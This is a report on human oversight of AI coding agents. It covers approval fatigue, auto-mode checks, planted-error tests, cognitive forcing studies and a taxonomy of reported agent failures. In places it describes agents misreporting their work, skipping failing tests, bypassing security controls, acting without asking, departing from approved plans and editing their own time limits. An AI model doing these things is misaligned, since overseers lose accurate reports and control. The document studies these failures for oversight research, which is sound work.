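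This is better evidence than the Polish comparison because the AI was absent both before and after, but it does not rule out harm. The experienced doctors' result is uncertain enough to be consistent with a true fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest growths, and small ones may be what the Polish doctors were missing, since they found as many advanced adenomas as before. Together, the studies make a rapid and general loss of skill unlikely. None of them tests doctors who have used AI every day for years, or who never learned to work without it.

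### From mammograms to agents

Every reader of every screening image is asking whether it shows cancer, and a biopsy or two years of follow-up eventually gives the answer. MASAI could therefore report that a score of 10 meant one cancer in 14 examinations and a score of 1 to 7 about one in 5,000. A company that wanted an AI monitor to score an agent's work this way would need people to examine many low-scoring tasks closely enough to find silent defects, and the results might not hold for the next kind of task. In the billing migration, the equivalent of an interval cancer would be an error discovered when a customer complained about next month's bill, and some customers would pay without noticing.

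Users also want different things from an agent, whereas every woman at a screening clinic wants to know about the same disease. A radiologist can read a mammogram well without knowing much about the woman, but the overseer of the billing migration has to know about the discounts. An agent trained against a monitor may also learn to look harmless to it, whereas tumours do not adapt to the screening software.

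Handing over routine work is also less risky in breast screening than in overseeing an agent. Eleven of MASAI's 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year, so they still had plenty of practice after giving up some readings, and one woman's image gives little information about the next woman's. An agent's routine steps all belong to the same project, and an overseer who skips half of them may miss the facts needed to judge the rest. The experiments with programmers found this kind of loss after a single session.

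The effect of a missing mark probably carries over to AI oversight, because it depends on how people search rather than what they search for. An overseer whose monitor highlights three suspicious commands is likely to study those three and skim the others, which contain any defects the monitor missed. The Polish timetable is also worth copying. A company could switch its monitor off on randomly chosen days and compare how many planted errors its overseers catch with how many they caught before they had the monitor. This comparison isn't possible for overseers who have had the monitor since their first day.

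## Records and fieldwork from deployed agents

Unlike the radiologists in MASAI, who followed a fixed procedure, people who use AI agents in their jobs mostly decide for themselves which actions an agent may take without asking and how much of its output to read. The evidence on what they do comes from one company's usage logs and its study of its own staff, from fieldwork in a laboratory, and from users' complaints. Because nobody assigned these people to a way of working or planted errors for them to find, the evidence is better at showing how overseers behave than at showing which arrangement keeps them informed.

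### What users let through

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Users may be reading the plans and only clicking through the commands, but these rates alone aren't enough to show that.

The two rates are hard to compare because people have little reason to refuse a safe command but may reject a safe plan that isn't what they want. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a user who spent a long time reviewing a plan because the agent kept proposing unnecessary parts, such as a new email service when the project already had one. That user understood something about the project that the agent did not. But the overseer of the billing migration might reject a plan because it would run during office hours, approve a version that runs at night, and never learn about the discounts.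 A rejection shows that the person wanted something different, but not that they understood the rest of the plan. The 39% also doesn't measure how carefully people read the plans they approved.

An agent may also depart from a plan after the user approves it. Among the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected from users' posts, 11.5% were departures from what the user expected the agent to do, including plans the user had agreed to. "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else," one user complained. This figure is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often agents depart from their plans. Still, an overseer who relies on the plan and stops watching once the agent starts may come away with a wrong idea of what the agent did.

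Many users had set up the agent so that it rarely asked them to approve a command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow every command. Others allow an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives, so the agent can use it to do almost anything, including delete files. Anthropic puts the two kinds at 5% and 43%, but its wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. Nearly half of active users had rules this broad if the figures cover all active users, and about a quarter did if they cover only those who wrote rules.

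62% of users had at some point chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. The 97% approval rate excludes any actions the agent took without asking these users.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's alternative to prompts is auto mode, the automatic check that stopped far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 paid testers did. To compare auto mode with prompts in real use, the company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's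 entire source code 10.

Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

But these are percentages of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may not have flagged the same proportion in each mode. Suppose users ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 automatic ones. About six manual sessions (6.3% of 100) and seven automatic ones (2.4% of 300) would be harmful, so the automatic check would look safer even though slightly more harm occurred under it. If the systems instead flagged a smaller proportion of automatic sessions, the check's advantage would be larger than it looks. Anthropic published the rates but not the counts needed to tell which happened.

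Users also chose their mode, since auto mode did not become the default until August. Some engineers switch out of auto mode for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories for Anthropic, describes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, who verifies every call by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, the manual sessions contain more of the work in which an agent could delete production data. That alone could produce a gap, even if people reviewed commands as well as the check does.

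Even in manual mode, a person may not have seen the harmful command. A user with a rule allowing Python could get no prompt, whereas auto mode ignores such broad rules. Part of the gap between the modes may therefore reflect the difference between an automatic check and no check. A model that grades how explicitly a user asked for something can use only the record, which may not show what the user meant.

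The experiment with testers did not depend on users' choices, and its results were in the same direction, so the check plausibly prevents some harm that users would approve. The flagged sessions are poor evidence of how much harm it prevents.

Neither comparison measured what users understood, which auto mode also changes. According to Vorwerck, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. A user may therefore rejoin the work just after the agent has tried several actions that the check blocked as dangerous, none of which the user watched. Bainbridge's operator had the same problem when called to the control room by an alarm.

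### Letting a model sort the queue

Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a prototype of a version of this arrangement. It sent each of the agent's proposed actions to a small AI model, which approved the routine ones, about 90%, and posted anything sensitive to a chat channel, where a person decided. With 200 actions in a day, a person would have had about 20 to judge.

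This resembles hybridization, but the model sorted actions by how sensitive they were, while Jain and colleagues sorted by how sure the AI was of its answer. One advantage of sorting by sensitivity is that a sensitive action reaches a person even when the AI is confidently wrong about it. But the model, like the monitor in the billing migration, would not send a person a harmful action that looked harmless. Vorwerck doesn't count the mistakes among the 90%, so we know that one engineer found this workable, but not how safe it was.

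Zhou dropped the prototype when auto mode arrived, and now often runs three or four sessions at once, checking in when necessary. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three sets of code changes to review. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code on Zhou's behalf, Zhou reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, also does not let the agent message other people without approval.

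All three engineers reserve for themselves the actions that would affect someone else or be hard to undo. This is a sensible way to ration approvals, but a rule based on stakes doesn't identify the routine work that teaches them enough to judge a high-stakes action. Anthropic also chose these customers to promote its product, so their satisfaction is unsurprising.

### Where the saved time goes

The fullest account of what people do with the time comes from Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the agents its employees directed in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that engineers were also saving code changes at five times the rate of six months earlier.

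Nobody could read all of this. The software engineer Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, picks out the report's estimates of how long a person would need to read one week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
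| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who spent 40 hours only reading would get through less than a tenth of the output. Much of it probably isn't worth reading, but a person or a system has to decide which parts are.

*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports that employees responded with "meta-work", such as building tools that make agents' activity visible and monitoring chains of agents. According to the report, meta-work rose from 10% of the average employee's interactive sessions with Claude in fall 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. In infrastructure teams it was 29%.

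The 22% figure counts sessions, which can be short or long, so it does not mean that people spend 22% of their working time supervising. It misses engineers who read an agent's code in an ordinary editor, and it includes sessions in which people hand the supervision itself to AI. Hochstein's examples include an agent that sorts other agents' requests and an agent that reviews another's output. The rise shows that managing agents has become a larger part of what employees use Claude for. Whether those employees understand more as a result depends on what they do with the tools, which the figure does not measure.

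People use some of the time they save to do more work. In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic found that people spent slightly less time on each kind of task and produced considerably more. They would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. People may also be giving agents bigger jobs. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% in seven months.

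Some of the freed time goes into meetings. The median employee spends 20% more time in them than a year ago, partly because the company has grown. Among technical staff who manage nobody, the increase is 16%. Meetings could help overseers understand intent and context better without reading logs, since colleagues are a good source for facts like who needs which server and what a customer was promised. The report doesn't test this.

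Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. The report treats human attention as the bottleneck, but Hochstein points out that it never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. For oversight, an idle agent does no damage, and the person may spend some of the wait reading and thinking. A company that tried to shorten the wait could cut that reading and thinking time too.

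Agents also do little to help people choose what to attend to. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this with the challenges that Klein and others set out for human-machine teamwork, one of which is that an agent must be able to recognise what its human partners are doing and what they intend. An agent that lacks this ability cannot tell when it is worth interrupting them.

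Employees have tried to answer agents' questions in advance by writing standing instructions. The number of these instructions grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year, according to Fortin, whose company sells software for managing agents' requests. They resemble the agendas that Baum and colleagues propose, and they need the same upkeep. Agents kept sending one employee requests for T-shirts and mugs because a months-old document still named that person as the contact. An outdated line about who may delete what would be more serious.

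The change in hiring may matter more in the long run. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the junior share of Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Junior engineers have traditionally done well-defined, routine tasks, and agents now do many of those. Hochstein objects that an industry which stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators. For now, Anthropic can hire people who learned their judgement elsewhere.

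Anthropic sells the agents it describes, and its employees are more willing to use them than those at most companies. Its figures show heavy use at an early stage, and other companies may or may not come to use agents in the same way.

### Following an agent's method in a laboratory

Usage logs show what people clicked but seldom why they missed an error. Passi and Singh describe individual errors in more detail in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026. They did fieldwork with biologists and computer scientists who test whether coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can do ordinary laboratory analyses in a way scientists would accept.

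Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components: knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, observation of what it is doing, control over what it may do, and the ability to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button doesn't help an overseer who can't tell when to press it. Yet in the systems they observed, builders concentrated on intervention and to some extent control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

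Human control can also be weaker than it looks if an agent can change the limits set for it. When the company Sakana AI tested an agent for automating research, the agent ran into time limits on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend them.

People exercise these abilities by auditing the agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering the agent beforehand. All three proved difficult in the laboratory.

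In the auditing case, the agent had to use videos of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed.

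Suppose four flies speed up by 1, 2, 3 and 6 millimetres per second when the light comes on, an average of 3. An agent that mistakenly uses one fly's change instead of the average would still get the right answer if it picked the third fly, but would get double the right answer if it picked the fourth. Checking the answer would catch the mistake only in the second case. The researchers found the problem by going through how the agent had reached its result.

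Such reviews take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents were asked which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At the reading speed used in the Anthropic estimates, a person checking this one trivia answer would spend 29 minutes reading.

The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, showed them a much easier way to monitor another task, which was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "swing" (in the air) or "stance" (on the ground). Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines do not rise and fall in opposition, something has already gone wrong. A computer can draw this plot, leaving the interpretation to a person who knows how flies walk and can judge it at a glance.

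Ryo also liked using a simple rule for the labels, in which the leg is swinging above a certain speed and planted below it. A trained classifier might do as well or better, but Ryo could see the cut-off as a line on the graph and check it against the signal. An overseer who can choose the agent's method may have reason to prefer one they can inspect.

But a plausible plot can hide an error. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers it 1. An agent that passes data between the two without adjusting for this shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs, and the legs still alternate on the graph. Comparing a few labels with the video might expose the error. Ryo knew about this problem, but someone without that experience would have no reason to check.

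This case is weaker evidence about live monitoring than its place in the study suggests. The team ran the agents and examined the results afterwards, rather than watching continuously. A real-time overseer would have to notice the same signs while the agent moved on to the next step.

The team argued over how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. A minimal prompt gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into a test of what the agent could do by itself. In ordinary use this wouldn't matter, because the user wants the right answer however it comes about. But spelling out every important detail takes the user knowledge and time, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating, while a sparse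 prompt leaves the agent to fill the gaps with its own assumptions. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one made it produce more text and so cost more to run.

Passi also co-wrote the paper by Mitchell and colleagues on users' double role, so the two works are not independent. The laboratory was an unusually good place to catch errors, because the team's job was to find out where agents fail and its members had reference answers and expert knowledge. A biologist who only wanted the result of the fly experiment would probably have accepted it. The fieldwork shows convincingly how a silent defect can arise and why people miss it when the result looks correct, but evidence from one laboratory cannot show how common such defects are.

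### The failures users report

For a wider range of failures, Mittal and colleagues turned to Reddit. They collected 163,487 posts from eight forums about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model searched them for cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect or want. The researchers left out simple inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, which the researchers sorted into 23 types and seven groups:

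| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | Running on long after progress has stopped |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting a file as updated when it was not |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Taking a consequential step without asking |
| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | Agreeing with the user against the evidence |
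| Exposing information | 2.5% | Giving out customers' names |
| Gaming the measure of success | 1.9% | Skipping failing tests so that the rest pass |

Misrepresentation matters most to an overseer who relies on the agent's own summaries. One agent reported updating 15 files, but the user later found that one of them was unchanged. Users complained more often about agents taking serious steps without asking (4.2%) than about agents asking needlessly (1.2%). This can be consistent with the evidence of approval fatigue, because users who tire of prompts can switch them off, and the remaining problem is then that agents don't ask when they should.

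These shares describe only the failures people post about, not all the failures that happen. Two researchers checked a sample of 95 posts and found that the model's labels were nearly always right, but that it had missed about a third of the failures. A more serious gap is that the posts leave out failures people never noticed.

The researchers therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 failure types, said whether they had met each failure, and rated how serious and how noticeable it was. People tended to expect the more serious types to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). One such type was bypassing a security control, which only 5 of 17 people said an agent had done to them, whereas 15 of 17 had met an agent that agreed with them too readily. The true number for bypassed controls could well be higher than 5, because a bypass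 may not appear on the screen as flattery does.

The noticeability ratings are opinions about scenarios, and nobody tested whether participants could detect the failures. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than people who had not, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to handle it, met mostly mild cases, or noticed only those that were easy to notice.

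One participant threw away an agent's unwanted changes and redid the work by hand, yet rated the failure as only slightly serious. The same person has gone back to reading every changed line before accepting it, because the agent's summary left things out and is not reliable enough to replace that routine reading.

The survey also shows that people recall few of the agent failures they have experienced. Before seeing any scenarios, participants had to describe a time when an agent failed them. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific case that met the researchers' definition, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. How often people recalled a type was unrelated to how many recognised it from a scenario. An overseer listing what an agent should stop and ask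 about will therefore probably omit failures they have already experienced.

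## Tests of measures that keep overseers engaged

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who approve an agent's work get less practice at looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and doubting a conclusion than people who do the work themselves. This applies Bainbridge's argument about lost skill to agents. They also explain how training could make the problem worse and list remedies.

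Some of their evidence is indirect. They cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity, but brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone catches an agent's errors. The follow-up studies in colonoscopy found no rapid, general loss of skill. The claim is plausible for people who delegate for years, but hardly anyone has studied them.

### Approvals as training data

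Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve the agents' actions. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could result. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads well. If the developer counts the approval as a success, training favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These give the next overseer less reason to stop and think, so careless approvals become more common.

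This could happen without anyone intending it, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the billing agent can present its plan in two ways. The frank version mentions 300 notes that contain percentages and asks what to do with them. The smooth version says only that the agent will move every record. Attentive overseers approve the frank version 70% of the time and the smooth one 50%, while tired overseers approve them 60% and 95% of the time. If four in five overseers are tired, the frank version gets 62% approval and the smooth one 86%. Training on approvals would then teach the agent to leave out the question about the discounts, even though attentive overseers prefer the version that asks it.

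There is some evidence for parts of the loop: Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred models that flattered them, and tests in which agents concealed their failures. But they call the loop a potential one, and nobody has shown the whole of it operating in a deployed agent. Its strength depends on how much developers train on users' approvals. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are moving towards feedback from AI, and regard this as a loss of human correction, but it would also weaken the loop.

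### Six groups of remedies

Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups. The table's last column, which is not part of their inventory, separates measures that reassign work from those that require more of people without changing the division of work.

| Group | Examples | Effect on who does what |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording your own view first, answering a question before approving | None, but more effort |
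| Decision design | Letting the agent act alone within limits, automatic checks, reviewing a batch at once | Moves some checks to machines and changes when people review |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times, planting known errors, auditing past decisions | None, but shows how well people are reviewing |
| Training and exercises | Regularly doing the task without AI, learning which errors to expect | Exercises return some work to the person |
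| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts, rotating between assisted and unassisted work | Moves work between people, and sometimes back from the AI |
| Role design | Choosing competent reviewers who do not benefit from approval | Changes which person reviews |

The distinction matters because added effort uses the same limited attention. The overseer of the billing migration had 60 minutes for 120 checks. A compulsory 30-second pause before each check would take the whole hour. If a monitor handles 110 of the checks, the pauses before the other ten take only five minutes. An organisation may therefore have to hand over some work before its overseers have time to slow down on the rest.

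### Objections to the argument

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user must authorise, often as part of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects.

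People adapt, but only if they find out about their mistakes. The programmers who saw how their first solutions had performed later repaired more silent defects. Most users get no feedback like this, because a silent defect looks like a success. They may learn from these apparent successes to check less, as some drivers with experience of partial automation seem to have done. The objection is therefore reasonable for errors that soon become visible but weak for others.

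Another objection is that better explanations, logs and other tools will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but say that explanations can be wrong or increase trust, and that no display can cure the fatigue of a long session. Their doubts about explanations are well founded. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. That result also supports tools that make checking easier. Mitchell and colleagues' case for organisational remedies is weaker because they present no experiment showing that breaks or rotations help people who supervise agents.

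The last objection is that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, that failures are unavoidable in systems serving people with conflicting needs, and that training on the preferences of inattentive people could reward the wrong behaviour. Only the last point relies on the unproven loop. A well-aligned agent would ask about the discounts if it detected them, so a person would have fewer errors to catch. But alignment would not give the agent information about what the sales staff had promised, and someone would still have to verify that the agent was well aligned.

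### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt a person who might otherwise accept an AI's answer automatically. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a similar-tasting substitute that had less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

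Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Each forcing design required participants to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to reveal it. The analysis included 199 people, each of whom used two of the designs in the wider study. The table shows how well they identified the main source of carbohydrate when the AI got it wrong.

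| What people saw | Correct | Followed the AI | Made another mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 51% |
| Suggestion at once | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Suggestion with a forcing design | 27% | 48% | 26% |

Forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but they recovered only a little under half of the 41 points people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion. Having people answer first did not work significantly better than making them wait or click, so the experiment does not show that the benefit comes from committing to an answer.

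Across all the meals, accuracy was almost the same with forcing designs (57%) as with an immediate suggestion (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, people must have done slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. If that difference is real, forcing would lower total accuracy for an AI that was right more than about four-fifths of the time. An overseer might still accept lower total accuracy, because one missed deletion can do more harm than many needless corrections.

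This experiment is weak evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, although Mitchell and colleagues cite it for that claim. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at an average of 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, and their trust in the AI at 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was statistically significant, although people found the forcing designs more complex. A better reason to expect resistance is that people liked and trusted the system more when they did worse on the AI's errors. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* also reports a review of more than 100 studies that found people generally prefer to avoid mental effort.

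The results may not carry over to long sessions with agents. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies of over-reliance mostly used multiple-choice decisions with one right answer. *AI Watchdog* reports that forcing works more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions, but reports no known test against manipulation over a long conversation with an AI.

The study by Recchia and colleagues suggests a further limit, since its participants gave their own estimates first and still ended up no more accurate than GPT-4. No group skipped this step for comparison, so it may have helped a little. But a person who knows nothing about surgery has no firm view to set against the AI's, whereas everyone in the meal task could at least see the plate.

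Answering first also means doing the task, which removes much of the reason for giving it to an AI. An overseer cannot plan the whole billing migration just to compare their plan with the agent's. Before opening the agent's plan, they could spend a few minutes writing down two or three things that might go wrong, which might remind them of the discounts. Evidence-only assistance takes a different approach and never shows the AI's verdict.

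### Questions about a plan

Agents increasingly present a plan before they act, and answering a question about a plan takes less effort than writing a plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such questions in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Participants saw an AI's plan and the draft based on it, and rated how ready both were for use. They then answered questions about the plan, gave a second rating and wrote feedback. These participants saw the AI's work before answering questions, unlike those who had to choose their own ingredient first.

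One group had to say what a step of the plan assumed. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The researchers put an error into three of the five plans: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who imagined a step failing accepted it most often. These two groups differed from each other by a statistically significant amount, but neither differed significantly from the control group. According to the paper's abstract, the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", which could give the impression that it clearly worked better than asking no question.

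A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the raw results. The assumptions group had the highest accuracy in the raw results, but in the adjusted analysis its odds of accurate feedback were less than half the control group's. The adjusted analysis also reverses which tasks were harder. This could be because accurate and inaccurate answers were swapped in the adjusted analysis, in which case it would favour asking about assumptions. Until someone settles this, the experiment is poor evidence for or against asking about assumptions.

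In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions led those who had skipped the plan to go back to it, and often to the source material too. One person realised that the AI had wrongly assumed it had access to certain information. Six of the 12 preferred the question about assumptions, four preferred the one about a failed step, and only one preferred no question. In the main experiment, the questions did not detectably increase the effort people reported.

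### Planning and acting together with an agent

Letting people change an agent's plan gives them part of the work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this separately from letting people control each step. The 248 participants used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, including paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve, correct or replace each action before it ran, and others could do both or neither. The table shows how often the tasks ended correctly.

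| | Agent acts alone | Person controls each action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan unchanged | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

Involving people did not reliably improve the outcome. Editing slightly lowered the plans' average quality, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5, mostly because people made good plans worse. In an alarm-setting task where the original plan was correct, success fell from 95% to 75% among people who edited plans but left the actions to the agent. Editing plans also made the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating.

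People did help where the agent had made a particular mistake. One user request was to buy euros and then sell dollars, but the plan put both transactions into a single step, so the agent carried out only one. Nobody succeeded with the original plan, while 10% to 13% did when they could edit it. In a travel task, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Reviewing the plan could not have prevented this, because the plan was sound. People who controlled the agent's actions got this right 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 3% or 6% for those who did not.

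The researchers also asked whether people trusted each plan. Among those who could not edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the three flawed plans. Across all six tasks, people's trust matched the plan's quality half the time, the same rate as if they had trusted every plan. Editing did not improve this.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those in use in 2026, and some of the errors came from the experiment's rule that each step must contain exactly one action. Participants had the same task description as the agent and no colleagues, customers or earlier projects to draw on, whereas the user who rejected an unnecessary email service knew what the project already contained. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well plan review brings out facts that only the overseer has. It does give good reason to doubt that being able to edit a plausible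 plan is enough for people to find its flaws.

### Reviewing a batch

In batch review, the agent completes a logical unit of work and a person then examines all its changes together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people can judge related actions side by side. It would help reviewers catch changes that are harmful only in combination, such as the five steps that sent customer records out of a company.

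The right batch size depends on how much work it takes to go back and fix an error. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of an error that spoils everything after it. Each check takes two minutes and finds any error, and each spoiled step takes a minute to redo. Checking and redoing work takes over three hours in total with a check after every step, about 39 minutes with one check at the end, and about 20 minutes with a check every 20 steps. These figures ignore new errors made while redoing steps. They also make large batches look better than they are, because reading 20 steps usually takes longer than reading one. Batch review also doesn't help with an action that can't be undone, such as deleting the old billing database, unless the batch ends just before it.

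*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports a user study comparing confirmation at intermediate points with confirmation at the end, which the paper describes as the dominant arrangement in agents at the time. The study addresses when people should check, not whether checking in batches helps them understand more. The students who reviewed an agent's changes file by file did know their code better, but they had also been better programmers beforehand.

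### Giving the task back for a while

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned an automated task to the people who had been watching it. During three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation, participants monitored an automated system that checked the engines while they kept a target aligned by hand and managed fuel.

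All three groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. A second group did so only if they had been monitoring poorly, and a control group never did. When the automation resumed after the manual work, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than before.

The manual work took ten minutes in 90, or 11% of the time. Some of the effect lasted into later blocks of monitoring, which is encouraging given that the suspicion raised by a visible failure seems to fade after a single correct result. A plausible reason is that doing the task reminds people what normal readings look like and where to find them, while an alarm only signals that something went wrong.

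Later results are mixed. The thesis *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* describes a four-session experiment with 54 students, half of whom repeatedly got a task back while the other half never did. It reports that getting the task back improved detection and response times. Another experiment, with about 60 participants, found no significant effect from returning a monitoring task midway.

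Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes during the task. Adaptive automation improved the detection and handling of failures by about 0.30 standard deviations and reduced workload by about 0.50. But many of these systems took work away from people when they were busy, so the averages do not isolate the effect of giving work back. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills long term. Two tested manual performance afterwards, and one found no difference while the other found a slight decline.

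The way the change is made may also matter. Johnson found the smallest and least consistent benefits when a drop in the person's performance triggered the change, and some people felt they were being corrected. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) found that 40 novices did a simulated air traffic control task better under automation when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it. A company might therefore do better to schedule manual work for everyone than to assign it in response to mistakes.

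For the billing migration, the overseer could convert 20 customer records by hand before reviewing the agent's work. While deciding where each piece of information belongs, the overseer will notice a discount that has no place in the new system, if one of the 20 customers has one. With 300 such customers among 40,000, a random 20 would include one only about 14% of the time, so choosing records with unusual notes would be better. Unlike a pause or an extra question, this exercise teaches the overseer about the job itself. However, simulator monitoring is much simpler than overseeing coding agents, and no experiment has yet shown the same benefit for their overseers.

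### Planting known errors

Airport security software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, so that supervisors can see whether screeners notice them. Mitchell and colleagues propose testing the overseers of AI agents in the same way, with planted errors called canaries. If overseers miss them, the organisation could order a break, a change of task or more training.

Planted errors have already proved useful for measurement. In a test, Anthropic planted one dangerous command per session and found that people were far less likely to stop it after 50 prompts than at the start.

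A few planted errors are not enough to judge any one person. An overseer who normally catches 60% of them will miss two in a row 16% of the time by chance. To detect a fall from 60% to 40% reliably, a company would need roughly 100 planted errors before the change and 100 after it. That is practical across a department but not for one employee in a week. Thin evidence can justify ordering a break, which does little harm if it wasn't needed, but not a poor performance review. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without supervising better.

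There is less evidence that planted errors keep people alert. In the life-support simulator, people who had seen the aid fail checked more afterwards. This result and the programmers' improvement after feedback both suggest that people should find out promptly which errors they missed. Neither experiment tested planting errors regularly over weeks of work.

The kinds of error an organisation plants also affect what overseers learn to look for. If every planted error is an obviously destructive command, overseers will become good at spotting destructive commands but may still miss a silent defect, such as a discount copied into a notes field. Realistic silent defects are harder to make because whoever invents them has to know the setting well. The organisation also has to remove them reliably afterwards, or the test could cause the kind of incident it was meant to prevent.

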